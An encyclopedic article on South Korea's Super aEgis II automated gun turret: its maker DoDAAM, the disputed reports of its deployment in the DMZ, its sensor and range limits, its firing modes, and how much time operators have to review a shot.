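# The Super aEgis II gun turret and South Korea's export of automated gun stations

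## The turret, its maker and the purpose it was built for

The Super aEgis II is an electrically driven gun mount from South Korea that uses its own cameras to search for and track people, and can shoot at them. DoDAAM Systems, a defence electronics company in Daejeon, showed it in 2010 at Korea Robot World, a trade fair. Its standard weapon is a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun, which a buyer can exchange for a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. The maker says it detects a person up to 3 km away in daylight and 2.2 km at night. A New Atlas reporter who inspected it at the fair described a 140 kg unit in *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets*. It could stand on a fixed base or ride on a vehicle, with a cable or wireless link to headquarters, and had a "fully autonomous mode" and a manual one.

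Those two settings put the machine in two categories. A remote weapon station is a powered gun mount with cameras that an operator aims and fires from somewhere else. A sentry gun is a gun station that itself detects and tracks targets in a guarded area, and may be able to fire on them. An undated catalogue page, Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, classes the turret as a "remote controlled weapon station" but lists autonomous firing among its features. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), count it among the robotic sentry weapons, of which they found only three models in the world. Which category best describes a particular gun on a base depends on its autonomy setting, meaning the firing mode chosen for the delivered weapon in software or by a lock.

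The modes differ in what the operator has to do. With human confirmation (human-in-the-loop), the gun cannot fire until a person approves the shot. With supervised automatic fire (human-on-the-loop), it fires by itself unless a person watching stops it. With unsupervised automatic fire (human-out-of-the-loop), it fires by itself and nobody watches in real time. "Automatic" here means that the machine starts firing on a target it has selected, with no human decision about that target. The word's usual meaning for firearms is that the weapon keeps shooting while someone holds the trigger.

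### A simulator company with a sideline in guns

DoDAAM made flight simulators before it made weapons. 항공우주's *(주)도담시스템스*, a profile published in the Korean aerospace industry's trade magazine in about 2007, traces the company's origins to Samsung Aerospace in the mid-1990s. Samsung was then leading development of the Korean jet trainer that became the T-50, and Korean firms were well behind foreign ones in aircraft electronics. Samsung wanted an in-house team modelled on Israel's Elbit Systems. That team worked in Sacheon on control electronics for the KF-16 fighter and the T-50. When the country's aircraft makers merged their aviation businesses into Korea Aerospace Industries, the team reorganised, and in 2000 it became a separate company. The military news site StrategyPage (2020) writes that a "larger Korean Aeronautics Corporation" founded DoDAAM, which appears to be a shortened version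 of the same history.

Korea Aerospace Industries Association's *가상 훈련장비 개발회사 '도담시스템스* (August 2000) describes the new firm in its title as a developer of virtual training equipment, and this remained its main business. It built simulators for the F-4 and F-5 fighters, the T-50 and the UH-60 helicopter. It also built a trainer for crews of the Mistral anti-aircraft missile, who could seldom practise with live missiles because each one cost so much. In 2002 it won a government technology mark for the servo control that reproduces the force of a pilot's stick. A turret also needs servo control to swing a heavy gun onto a walking person, so moving from simulators to turrets was probably a smaller step than it looks. According to 항공우주, simulators made up about 74% of the business around 2007, avionics 20% and intelligent robots 6%. DoDAAM said it planned to increase the robot share.

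The robots began with the aEgis, a small mount for an infantry weapon. According to Army Guide's *aEgis Robot*, it carried an M16 rifle or an M60 machine gun and weighed 25 kg unarmed. 항공우주 describes it as a guard that opens fire automatically when something suspicious appears, but also lists three restraints: the gun could shoot only forwards, its users could set the area in which it worked, and a "semi-automatic" setting let it fire only under the direction of a central control room, to prevent accidental shots. With that setting, DoDAAM had put something close to human confirmation into a smaller gun by about 2007, before the best-known story about the Super aEgis II, in which the company added safeguards because customers feared mistakes.

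Army Guide's *aEgis II Robot* describes a successor with the same weapons and a video tracker. The "Super" models then moved up to the heavy machine gun and the grenade launcher, with a portable anti-aircraft missile as a further option. The catalogue shows little difference between the two Super models. Army Guide's *Super aEgis I Robot* lists the same dimensions, weight (120 kg without a weapon) and armament as the Super aEgis II. The only clear mechanical difference is that the older mount can point its gun 40 degrees below the horizontal, compared with 20 for the newer one. DoDAAM also sold a control console for these guns, with a digital map, up to sixteen channels of recorded video, and a speaker and microphone.

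The Athena was a gun mounted on an unmanned vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen call it a version of the Super aEgis II, but 항공우주 dates an Athena to between 2000 and 2005, so the name is older than the turret and has probably covered more than one machine. 항공우주 also reports that the aEgis served in the Iraq war and proved its worth there, and that DoDAAM was using this record in export talks with other Middle Eastern countries. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat an allegation that the South Korean army used the Athena in combat in Iraq, but add that very little public information exists about it. The 항공우주 article is a trade association's profile of one of its own members, which is close to advertising, so the Iraq service is best read as a company claim. The export talks are easier to believe, since a firm has less reason to invent them, and they mean that DoDAAM was seeking Middle Eastern buyers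 about three years before it showed the Super aEgis II.

Little is public about what became of the company. Craft's *DoDaam Systems*, an undated business directory entry, lists a private, active firm at a Daejeon address, with Choi Kyu Sun as chief executive and submarine simulators, airborne recorders, unmanned surveillance systems and robots among its products. Because such entries can go unchanged for years, this one is weak evidence that DoDAAM was still trading in 2026, and it does not show whether the company still sold the turret. In 2020, StrategyPage described the Super aEgis II as in service in South Korea and the Gulf.

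### The border

South Korea wants such guns to guard the demilitarized zone, or DMZ, a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide that has separated it from North Korea since the armistice of 1953. Despite the name, large armies face each other across it. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) mentions hundreds of past shootings and shellings in the zone, and StrategyPage (2011) describes a history of North Korean commandos slipping across. The whole length has to be watched day and night, yet nearly everything that moves there is an animal, because the absence of people has turned the zone into a nature reserve. Software that tells people from deer spares soldiers hours of watching empty footage, and a gun on a remote mount spares them from being shot at while they watch. 항공우주 made the same case for the aEgis, arguing that guard duty is long, tiring and dangerous,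 and that a machine can take over the main part of it.

A person in the DMZ is not necessarily an intruder, but a designer can be tempted to assume so because nobody is supposed to be there. This also makes the machine's task look simpler than it would elsewhere. StrategyPage (2020) notes that most of the people the South detects crossing are North Koreans trying to escape their country, and that a warning usually gets them to identify themselves or turn back.

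Two other sentry guns were developed around the same time. Samsung's SGR-A1, finished in 2006, was the other South Korean design for the border, and Boulanin and Verbruggen list it as retired by 2017. Israel's Sentry Tech, which the arms company Rafael completed in 2007, guards the fence around Gaza from unmanned armoured towers, and its operators work from a central location. Both reportedly alert an operator, who then decides whether to shoot.

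South Korea has continued to automate the border, though the later purchases on record are for surveillance. In *South Korea to deploy rail-mounted robot, AI-based surveillance systems*, Dominguez and Cazalet reported on trials of a rail-mounted robot and of software that analyses video and sound. Soldiers still largely operate the heavy machine guns at the front. The Korea Times (2026) describes the K6, a 12.7 mm gun, as a key weapon at front-line posts. A change to the practice of keeping these guns loaded appears to be a response to frequent accidental shots there.

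### Did the turret ever stand in the DMZ?

Boulanin and Verbruggen say that neither the Super aEgis II nor the SGR-A1 was ever deployed in the demilitarized zone (DMZ), because the armistice bars weapons there. Six years earlier, however, StrategyPage (2011) had reported that South Korea was installing unmanned guard towers along the DMZ, armed with Super aEgis II turrets, and that human operators controlled whether the turrets could fire. New Atlas had "no word" of a deployment in 2010. Army Technology, writing about 60 years after the armistice, called deployment along the border unconfirmed and said only that the agreement limits weapons there.

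SIPRI infers its answer from the terms of the armistice. The inference fails because a remotely fired 12.7 mm machine gun was in a DMZ guard post in 2020 despite those terms, so they cannot show that a similar gun was never there before. On 3 May 2020, North Korean bullets hit the South Korean post, and its crew tried to shoot back with what Asia Economy calls a "K-6 machine gun remote firing system", which soldiers operate from a control room to stay out of the line of fire. The gun did not fire, despite three attempts to get it working, and the military later traced the fault to a broken firing pin. United Nations Command (2020) investigated the exchange and found that both sides had violated the armistice, which Stars and Stripes (2025) summarises as a violation for firing the weapons. Heavy machine guns were still in the zone in April 2025, when a soldier accidentally fired a K6 from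 a guard post there (The Korea Times, *South Korean soldier accidentally fires machine gun at inter-Korean border*, 2025).

SIPRI's sentence after the denial, about trials of the SGR-A1 abroad, has a footnote citing a July 2010 newspaper report headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ". Boulanin and Verbruggen do not explain how the headline fits with their denial.

StrategyPage's 2011 article is even weaker evidence, because it names no source for the installation and gives two different accounts of the guns. It first describes Super aEgis IIs carrying 12.7 mm machine guns or grenade launchers, but later says the South Korean towers have 5.56 mm machine guns, "although some are said to have 12.7mm" ones. The SGR-A1 and DoDAAM's smaller aEgis use 5.56 mm guns, but no published armament list for the Super aEgis II includes that calibre. Most likely, the writer had heard of one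 gun on the border and gave it the name and brochure figures of another.

In 2020 StrategyPage identified the weapon that failed in the May exchange as a Super aEgis II and wrote that the South Korean army had bought most of the units made. The Korean accounts do not support this, which would have been the best evidence of all because it concerned a specific gun on a specific day. Asia Economy and Yang, in *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*, call the gun a remotely fired K6, and neither connects it with DoDAAM. That description fits the South Korean army's KR-6, which Stars and Stripes describes as a remotely operated variant of the K6. StrategyPage also guessed that the sensors might have found nobody to shoot at, whereas the military found a broken pin, and it dated the turret's introduction to 2015, four years after its own first article about it. StrategyPage's *AI And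 Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) adds no evidence, since it only repeats the outlet's story of the unmanned towers, now dated to sixteen years ago.

Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between "along" the DMZ and "in" it. South Korea's main fence and its line of outposts run along the zone's southern edge, outside it, and only the forward guard posts are inside. SIPRI and StrategyPage could both be right about a turret on the fence, which would be "along" the zone, as StrategyPage put it in 2011, without ever having been fielded "in" it.

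Army Technology calls the turret's deployment in the Demilitarized Zone "unconfirmed", which is the best-supported description. SIPRI's conclusion about the Super aEgis II is more credible than StrategyPage's, although the reason given for it is wrong. The one incident that was supposed to place the turret in the zone seems to have involved a different weapon, and no other evidence places it there. South Korea does not publish what equipment its guard posts use, so it is possible that the army bought some of the turrets quietly, or that DoDAAM supplied mounts that soldiers know by another name.

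How much DoDAAM relied on exports depends on how many turrets the South Korean army bought, which is uncertain. If the army was the main buyer, as StrategyPage reports, its preferences would have shaped the weapon and exports would have been extra income. If it bought few or none, DoDAAM had to rely on foreign buyers for a gun it had designed for the Korean border. Boulanin and Verbruggen report the turret in use at air bases and other critical sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

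## How the turret finds, follows and aims at a target

The turret's cameras search an area, and software picks out something warm or moving and follows it. A laser measures the distance, motors point the gun, and a gyroscope helps hold it on the target. Meanwhile, a network link sends the pictures to a control room. DoDAAM's sales material lists these parts but does not describe the software that connects them, so much of this explanation draws on published work about similar systems.

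### Searching an area

Army Guide lists a thermal camera and a colour camera with a zoom lens among the turret's sensors. The thermal camera forms its picture from the heat that people, animals and engines give off, so it works in complete darkness. It is uncooled, meaning it lacks the refrigeration unit of the most sensitive thermal cameras. This makes it cheaper and lighter but usually shortens its range. The list also includes a laser that lights the scene at night, and DoDAAM advertises image processing that improves the picture in fog, snow and rain.

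The thermal camera has a choice of two fields of view, because a lens that takes in more ground puts fewer pixels on each person. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that a 640 by 480 pixel thermal sensor on a car can classify a pedestrian up to 69 m away with a 50-degree view and up to 102 m away with a 32-degree view. Detecting people at 2.2 km requires a far narrower view. With a 5-degree view, for example, the mount would have to stop at 72 positions to cover a full circle. The turret therefore cannot watch everything within its advertised range at once, and can detect a person at that distance only when the camera is pointed at them.

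The range also depends on the sensors fitted. For the earlier aEgis, Army Guide gives a "standard" range of 2 km by day and 1.2 km by night, and an "extended" range of 3 km by day and 2 km by night. The Super aEgis II entry also lists different sensor packages, so a delivered turret may not match the published figures.

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, sentry guns recognize targets chiefly from patterns of heat and motion. In *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment*, Perreault, Ahmad and Czuboka (2023) describe one such process they developed at the defence company Thales. Their program compares each thermal frame with the background and keeps only what has changed. If a hot spot shifts slightly over three successive frames, the program treats it as a moving object and cuts out a small patch of the image around it. A neural network then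 classifies the patch as a target or a false alarm, and a zoom camera can turn towards a confirmed target for a closer look. Because the network processes only these patches, it needs only about 1 MB of memory. With typical thermal sensors for watching a vehicle's surroundings, the system has a range of more than 400 m.

This design relies on targets moving, so it can miss a person who lies still. The version trained on people also mistakenly detected a person in 2% of the test image patches that showed none. If the turret's cameras picked up 500 animals in the DMZ in one night, the same error rate would produce ten false alarms, assuming the animals are no harder to reject than the test images.

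The turret of 2010 probably used something simpler. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the target recognition software in service still compared images with stored templates, and that machine learning for this purpose was used only in the laboratory. The template-matching software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but made significantly more false detections in bad weather or cluttered scenes. They also note that developers lacked training images of human targets in particular.

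### Following and aiming

Once the software has a target, it has to match the person in one frame to the same person in the next, which is harder when several people are in view. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in the development of FarSight, a system that recognizes people from far away. When one person passed in front of another, a standard tracking program sometimes swapped their labels. FarSight's developers corrected this by storing details of each person's appearance. On a gun mount, a swap could leave the weapon following a bystander after the operator had selected someone else. DoDAAM advertises the sister model, the Super aEgis I, as able to track several intruders at once, but Army Guide's entry does not explain how it tells them apart.

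The laser range finder measures the distance to the target, which the cameras cannot measure well. The turret uses this distance to work out how far above the target to aim, because a bullet drops as it flies, and how far ahead of a moving target, because the bullet takes time to arrive. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes more than a second to cover 1 km, and in that time a walking person moves about a metre and a half. *SW CSW CROWS*, a US Army fact sheet on an American remote weapon station, lists a laser range finder, fire-control software and a correction for lead. DoDAAM's published specifications include the range finder but not the aiming calculation.

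The mount turns through a full circle and tilts from 60 degrees above the horizontal to 20 below. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing DoDAAM's website, give its speed as 60 degrees per second both horizontally and vertically, while Army Guide gives 90 degrees per second horizontally and 60 vertically, the same as the American station. Either speed is more than enough to follow someone on foot, since a person running across the gun's front at 5 m per second, 100 m away, moves through only about 3 degrees each second. But turning to a target directly behind the gun would take two seconds at the higher speed and three at the lower.

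Army Guide's entry is inconsistent. It gives the camera's zoom as both 30x and 35x, and the turret's height as both 786 mm and less than 760 mm. New Atlas gives the zoom as 35x. The two weights, 120 kg and "under 140 kg" without a weapon, are compatible, and the 140 kg in press reports may be the upper limit. The catalogue most likely combined two brochures for slightly different versions. The discrepancies suggest that nobody checked the figures against a real machine, so the detection ranges, which come from the same brochures, may be unchecked too.

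A gyroscope senses when the mount moves, and the motors counter the movement. According to New Atlas, this corrects both the camera and the gun after recoil, and would be most useful on a moving vehicle. A gyroscope can also counter wind that shakes the mount, but it cannot measure wind that pushes the bullet sideways, which matters more at long range. Gizmodo's *South Korea's Auto-Turret Can Kill a Man in the Dead of Night* is therefore only partly right that the gyroscope ensures accurate shots in high winds.

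DoDAAM's console, connected to the turret by a network link, has alarm lights, a panoramic view and automatic scanning. In an emergency, an operator can quickly switch the turret to manual control. A remote loading system lets the crew load the gun without approaching it. The cameras and the weapon can work together or independently, so an operator can apparently look at someone without pointing the gun at them. The autonomy setting determines whether the operator has to approve a shot.

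### What the cameras can distinguish, and how far away

Detection means noticing that something is there. Recognition means telling what class of thing it is, such as a person rather than a deer. Identification means telling which type within the class it is, such as a man rather than a woman. The 3 km and 2.2 km in the brochure are detection ranges, and the target must be much closer for recognition or identification.

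In the late 1950s, John Johnson, a US Army night-vision scientist, measured how much image detail people need to make out a target. He showed volunteers scale models through image intensifiers and recorded how many line pairs the image had to resolve across each target. A line pair is one dark stripe and one light stripe, or about two pixels on a modern screen. For a 50% chance of success, the volunteers needed about 1 line pair to detect a target, 4 to recognize it and 6.4 to identify it.

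The number of line pairs across a target falls in proportion to its distance. If a camera resolves one line pair across a person at distance *R*, a task that needs *N* line pairs is possible out to *R*/*N*. Taking the brochure ranges as the limits of detection gives these distances:

| Task | Line pairs needed | Thermal camera at night | Colour camera by day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 2,200 m | 3,000 m |
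| Recognition | 4 | 550 m | 750 m |
| Identification | 6.4 | about 340 m | about 470 m |

The calculation assumes clear air, a target that stands out equally well at every distance, a trained person watching the screen, and the same lens setting throughout. If DoDAAM measured the night range with the thermal camera's wider view, an operator could recognize people further away by switching to the narrower one. Johnson's thresholds were also approximate. Using the extremes of the margins he reported for detection and recognition gives a night recognition range of anywhere from about 340 m to 860 m.

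The brochure refers to a "man size target", which suggests that DoDAAM tested for an object of that size. But by "detection" the company may have meant that its engineers could tell the object at 2.2 km was a person, in which case every distance in the night column would be four times longer.

The distances in the table are rough estimates because of the limits of the Johnson criteria. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch write in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that the criteria suited the technology of 1958 but do not accurately reflect current research, which also includes the effects of weather, the surrounding scene and the target's position in it.

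Software has much the same limit as a human observer. According to *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, a typical neural network needs a pedestrian to be about 20 pixels tall in a thermal image to detect them with high confidence. Johnson counted line pairs across a target's narrower dimension, so a person half a metre wide and 1.8 m tall would meet his detection threshold at a height of only about seven pixels. The turret's thermal camera would show that person at least 20 pixels tall only within about 800 m, so even a modern network would have few pixels from which to detect them at 2.2 km.

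Good results at one distance may also not hold at another. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a network to recognize four types of vehicle in US Army thermal video from a desert. At 1 to 2.5 km, the distances in its training data, the network scored 99.6% on a standard measure of accuracy. At 3 km, a distance not in its training data, it scored 37.7% overall, 62.2% for a tank and 16.3% for a civilian pickup truck. People are smaller than vehicles and give off less heat, so they are likely to be even harder to recognize. A buyer would need results from tests at the distances and in the climate in which the turret would be used.

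Press reports have often confused the range of the sensors with the range of the gun. Gizmodo wrote that the turret could lock onto a person and fire at 3 km, but that is the colour camera's detection range. A 12.7 mm machine gun of the common M2 type has an effective range of about 1.8 km, so it cannot reliably hit someone 3 km away. The greater danger is at night between roughly 550 m and 1.8 km, where the gun can hit a target that the thermal camera shows too coarsely for dependable recognition. An operator asked to approve a shot there might see little more than a warm shape. Bullets that miss can fly more than 6 km and land well beyond the area that the sensors cover.

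### Explosives under clothing and friend-or-foe recognition

Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the Super aEgis II can sense whether a person is carrying explosives under their outer clothing. They also report that DoDAAM was working on a software update to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform. A 2015 BBC article is a source for both claims. The SIPRI survey gives no test data for either, such as the share of explosives found, the number of false alarms or the detection range, and the catalogue mentions neither ability.

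The claim about explosives is doubtful as stated, because none of the listed sensors can detect what a substance is made of. A thermal camera measures surface temperature. A thick object under a coat can block body heat and leave a cooler patch on the coat's surface, so the software might detect that someone is carrying something, but a water bottle or a bundle of papers could leave a similar patch. The patch is also fainter when clothing hangs loose or when the air is nearly as warm as skin, as it often is in a Gulf summer.

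By Johnson's rule, the turret's thermal camera would also have to be within about 330 m of a 30 cm wide package to show it clearly enough for recognition, even if the package were uncovered and contrasted well with its background. DoDAAM may have had an optional sensor in mind, or it may have meant that the turret can notice suspicious bulges at close range. Both explanations are more plausible than a general ability to find explosives.

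The uniform update was only a plan when SIPRI described it, and there is no public evidence that DoDAAM delivered it. Uniforms are hard for a camera to identify because armies choose patterns that blend into the background, and the markings that distinguish one army from another are small. At the resolution implied by the 3 km figure, the colour camera could recognize an 8 cm shoulder patch at about 120 m. Identification is harder at night because a thermal camera records heat and loses most of the colours and printed patterns.

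The closest recent evidence on camouflage comes from vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of 303 photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting or special covers. The vehicles were mostly close to the camera and remained easy to find, but the camouflage hid the details that distinguish similar models. Similarly, a camera would probably detect a soldier in a field more easily than it could identify whose uniform they were wearing.

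Other recent studies have tested software that tries to match a person on camera with someone on file. This is a different task from reading a uniform, but it shows how quickly useful detail disappears with distance. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers at distances of up to 100 m. With a long zoom lens at 100 m, each face was about 210 pixels wide, and none of the four recognition programs tested failed to match more than 2.5% of the images. Without the zoom, faces were 18 pixels wide, and error rates from a third-floor camera rose to between 37% and 44%, where guessing would give 50%. The turret has a zoom lens, so the zoom results are the fairer comparison at 100 m, but its advertised range is thirty times that distance.

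At longer distances, faces become nearly useless, and programs have to rely on a person's build and walk. In *TransFIRA+* (2026), a score for finding the right person by face alone was 41% on one set of videos but 4.4% on another, in which the typical face was 16 pixels tall. On the second set, adding the face to a body-based match barely helped. Clothing and movement are also not enough by themselves. *VReID-XFD* (2026) reports scores of about 19% for programs trying to find the same person again in aerial video from more than 80 m away.

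An army could try to avoid the uniform problem by putting its own soldiers on file so that the turret could recognize them. Liu and colleagues tested FarSight, a system that combines face, body shape and walk, on video taken from up to 1 km away and from raised cameras and drones. They set it so that only 1% of searches for people who were not on file returned a false match. At that setting, it missed 45% of the people on file when their faces were visible and 69% when their faces were not. A turret that treated everyone it failed to recognize as an enemy would endanger many of its own side's soldiers. A looser setting would miss fewer of them but accept more strangers as friends. Even perfect matching could not distinguish a farmer from an enemy soldier, because neither would be on file.

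### Civilians, fighters and people who surrender

Even a perfect picture of a person may not show whether the law allows anyone to shoot at them. Civilians can wear camouflage jackets, and fighters can wear ordinary clothes. According to *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Their protection therefore depends on what they are doing, and a camera may not have recorded the relevant act. A man carrying a spade near a fence could look the same in a picture whether he is burying a mine or repairing a ditch.

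Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that robotic sentry guns could recognize a target as human but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. Computer vision at the time could recognize walking, running or waving, but not why someone was running. Software has since become much better at describing a scene, and a newer system might infer a person's likely purpose from clues such as a weapon, a group's movements or the direction someone is walking. It still could not determine a purpose that the person has not shown.

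Surrender seems easier to recognize because raised arms are a familiar sign of it. Samsung's sentry gun, the SGR-A1, could reportedly detect this sign, and Boulanin and Verbruggen call it the only known exception among weapons that could not tell whether a target had surrendered. But the law also protects people who are out of the fight through injury, and a wounded soldier may be unable to raise their arms. A North Korean deserter crossing the DMZ at night may not raise their arms either, because they may not know the gun is there.

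A human guard would try to resolve such doubts by calling out. DoDAAM gave the turret a speech interface that can warn and question people, and their answers can provide evidence that a camera can't. This helps only if the person can hear the question, understands it and has time to respond. A person who stays silent may be an attacker ignoring the warning or someone harmless who didn't hear it.

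## Automatic fire, supervised fire and human confirmation

According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, DoDAAM first designed the Super aEgis II to detect a person, track them, question or warn them aloud, and shoot, all by itself. After prospective buyers reportedly asked for safeguards, the company revised the turret to offer three modes. The modes differ in what has to happen before the turret fires, while detection and tracking are presumably the same in all three.

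| | Human confirmation | Supervised automatic fire | Unsupervised automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds and tracks the person | Turret | Turret | Turret |
| Who decides to shoot | Operator | Turret | Turret |
| What the operator does | Enters a password, then gives a manual firing command | Watches, and can override the turret | Nothing in real time |
| Result if the operator does nothing | No shot | The gun can fire | The gun can fire |

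The last row matters most in practice. If the operator is asleep, distracted or unsure, the turret will not fire in confirmation mode but can fire in supervised mode.

The password keeps an intruder in the control room from firing the gun, or a soldier from firing it by leaning on the wrong button. It should also stop a software fault from firing a locked gun, provided that the lock works independently of the software that tracks targets. Entering the password shows only that someone is allowed to use the gun, so the manual command also requires them to decide whether to fire at the particular person on the screen.

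Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) mentions only the password. The password alone would be a weak safeguard, because an operator could enter it at the start of an eight-hour shift and leave the gun unlocked throughout. The manual command would then be the only check on each shot. Neither this article nor the SIPRI survey states how long the gun stays unlocked. Army Guide lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" for the Super aEgis II and a "Dual Safety" for the smaller aEgis, but explains neither.

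### Capability, modes, default and control

Reports on the turret often fail to distinguish what the machine can do, which firing modes the maker has installed, which mode is the default, and who can change the mode after delivery. Asian Scientist Magazine describes the gun as taking out targets "without human mediation", then reports that someone must enter a password to unlock it. Both descriptions can be true, because a gun capable of firing on its own can also have a mode that requires a password.

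The evidence that the turret can fire automatically is fairly good, since the SIPRI survey, the catalogue and the 2010 trade-fair report all describe it. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested the turret extensively in its autonomous mode, but it gives no source and says it is unclear whether a turret in that mode had ever shot anyone. The main account of the installed modes is SIPRI's, which lists three.

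Much less is known about the turret's factory default, the mode it would return to after a reset. DoDAAM said that all its users had chosen human confirmation, but that does not establish which mode was the default. If it were automatic fire, a crew restarting the system after a power cut could put it in that mode unintentionally.

The accounts also differ on who can change the setting. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that users "configured" the turret, which suggests that a customer can choose the mode. StrategyPage writes that most of the safety features can be modified at a customer's request to allow automatic fire, which suggests that DoDAAM does the work. A local commander who can pick the mode from a menu can turn off human confirmation at any time. If the company has to supply new software or remove a lock, it can refuse, and the change is likely to leave a record.

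Whether the turret is an "autonomous weapon" depends on whether one considers what it can do or how customers used it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as those that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Super aEgis II meets this definition in both automatic modes but not in the confirmation mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that sentry guns, as armies were using them in 2017, were closer to "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems", because the automation served mainly to keep watch. This fairly describes how customers used the guns, but not how easily they could have used them differently. A buyer who wanted automatic fire might need only to change a setting on the Super aEgis II, but would have had to alter Samsung's or Rafael's gun, which reportedly could only alert an operator.

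### Four hard cases

*Warfare* classes a sentry gun that shoots anything moving in an area as out of the loop, even if a commander can switch it on and off, because once it is on, it both selects and engages its targets. *Warfare* acknowledges that the difference between on the loop and out of the loop is one of degree, and it draws the line in a different place from SIPRI. Its example of an on-the-loop weapon is a self-aiming rifle that chooses when to fire at a target a person has selected, whereas in SIPRI's definition the machine selects the target too. Under SIPRI's definition, an off switch alone does not make the gun supervised, because the commander must also be watching the screen and have time to reach the switch.

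A broken data link changes the supervised mode most, because the operator can no longer override the gun. If the gun carries on as before, it is unsupervised, whatever the setting on the console. In the confirmation mode, the gun should not fire, since it cannot receive the operator's command. A designer can make the weapon shut down when the link fails. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Israel's Trophy, a system that shoots down missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, does this when it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle. But an enemy can then disarm the weapon by cutting a cable or jamming a radio. Army Guide lists "stand alone" operation for the Super aEgis II, which may mean running without a central console. There is no public account of what the turret does when its link fails.

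Having one operator watch several turrets, as StrategyPage reports is the practice, can have a similar effect. Suppose each turret raises an alert every ten minutes on average, usually for an animal, and the operator needs 30 seconds to judge it. One turret then takes up 5% of the operator's time and eight take up 40%, so with eight, a new alert has about a 40% chance of arriving while the operator is dealing with another. In the confirmation mode, the second alert has to wait, and an intruder may get through. In the supervised mode, the second gun may fire before anyone has looked at its picture.

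The last case is an operator who approves every alert. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites a warning by Bode and Watts that "human-in-the-loop" can come to mean pressing a confirmation button with little understanding of what the system is doing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, software that proposes financial actions has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. The paper recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject a proposal, and testing them with planted errors while blocking the resulting action.

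An army could do the same with a sentry gun by locking the trigger and showing the operator a recording of a farmer. A low rejection rate may simply mean that the software is accurate. But on a border where nearly everything that moves is an animal, an operator who never rejects any targets is almost certainly not checking them.

### How long an operator has

An attacker's speed and distance limit how much checking is possible. The times in the table are counted until the target reaches the turret. The recognition distances are based on the Johnson criteria, as before, for a person half a metre wide, a car 1.5 m high and a drone 30 cm across.

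| Target | Speed | First seen at | Total time | Recognizable from about | Time left then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner at night | 5 m/s | 2.2 km | 440 s | 550 m | 110 s |
| Vehicle by day | 20 m/s | 3 km | 150 s | 2.2 km | 110 s |
| Drone by day | 40 m/s | 1 km | 25 s | 450 m | 11 s |

Suppose an operator takes 5 seconds to notice an alert, 15 to zoom in and look, 5 to type the password, 30 to give a warning and wait for a reaction, 60 to consult a commander, and 5 to take a last look and fire. These durations are guesses, but their total of two minutes is plausible.

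Against the runner, the operator could complete the whole sequence with more than five minutes to spare. But for most of the runner's approach, the thermal camera shows only a warm shape. An operator who waits for a recognizable picture has 110 seconds left, slightly less than the full sequence needs. It makes sense to start the warning earlier, and StrategyPage writes that the turret's loudspeaker can reach people 3 km away. The sound would take more than six seconds to travel 2.2 km. The runner's voice would not carry back, so the operator would have to judge the response by whether the runner stopped or turned round.

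The operator has less time with some attackers. A runner with a rifle could start shooting from 400 m, which cuts the 110 seconds to 30. A person who steps out from behind a wall 100 m away reaches the turret in 20 seconds. If ten people run at once, then after they become recognizable the operator has an average of 11 seconds for each, the same as for the drone.

With the vehicle, the operator has about 30 seconds to spare if they start at first detection. If they wait until they can recognize the vehicle, or need to stop it well short of the turret, they probably have to skip the call to the commander. With the drone, noticing the alert, looking at the picture and firing take all 25 seconds, so someone would have to unlock the gun in advance and the operator would have to decide at a glance. The case for automatic fire is therefore stronger for guns sold against drones, including the Bullfrog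 turret described in Roaten's *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*.

An incoming missile leaves no time for a person to respond. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a vehicle's defence system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 m away. All 17 such systems in their survey carry out the whole sequence automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that defensive weapons of this kind are generally meant to fire by themselves only when people would be too slow. A person does have time to respond to a few people crossing open ground on foot, so automatic fire against them needs another justification, such as needing fewer staff.

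In the supervised mode, the operator has only the time between the turret's choice of target and its first shot to intervene, so a long approach does not necessarily give the operator more time. DoDAAM has not published the length of that interval. If the gun fires two seconds after it locks on, the operator has two seconds to stop it, even if the target is a runner who is still six minutes away.

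### How often people catch the machine's mistakes

Even with enough time, an operator may accept a wrong alert. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions automation bias. The experiments most similar to operating a sentry gun used simulated targets, and their results vary widely.

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then said from memory which symbol had marked one of the images, received random advice from a robot, and decided whether to fire a missile. When the advice contradicted their answer, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 participants, and 67.3% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy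 in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

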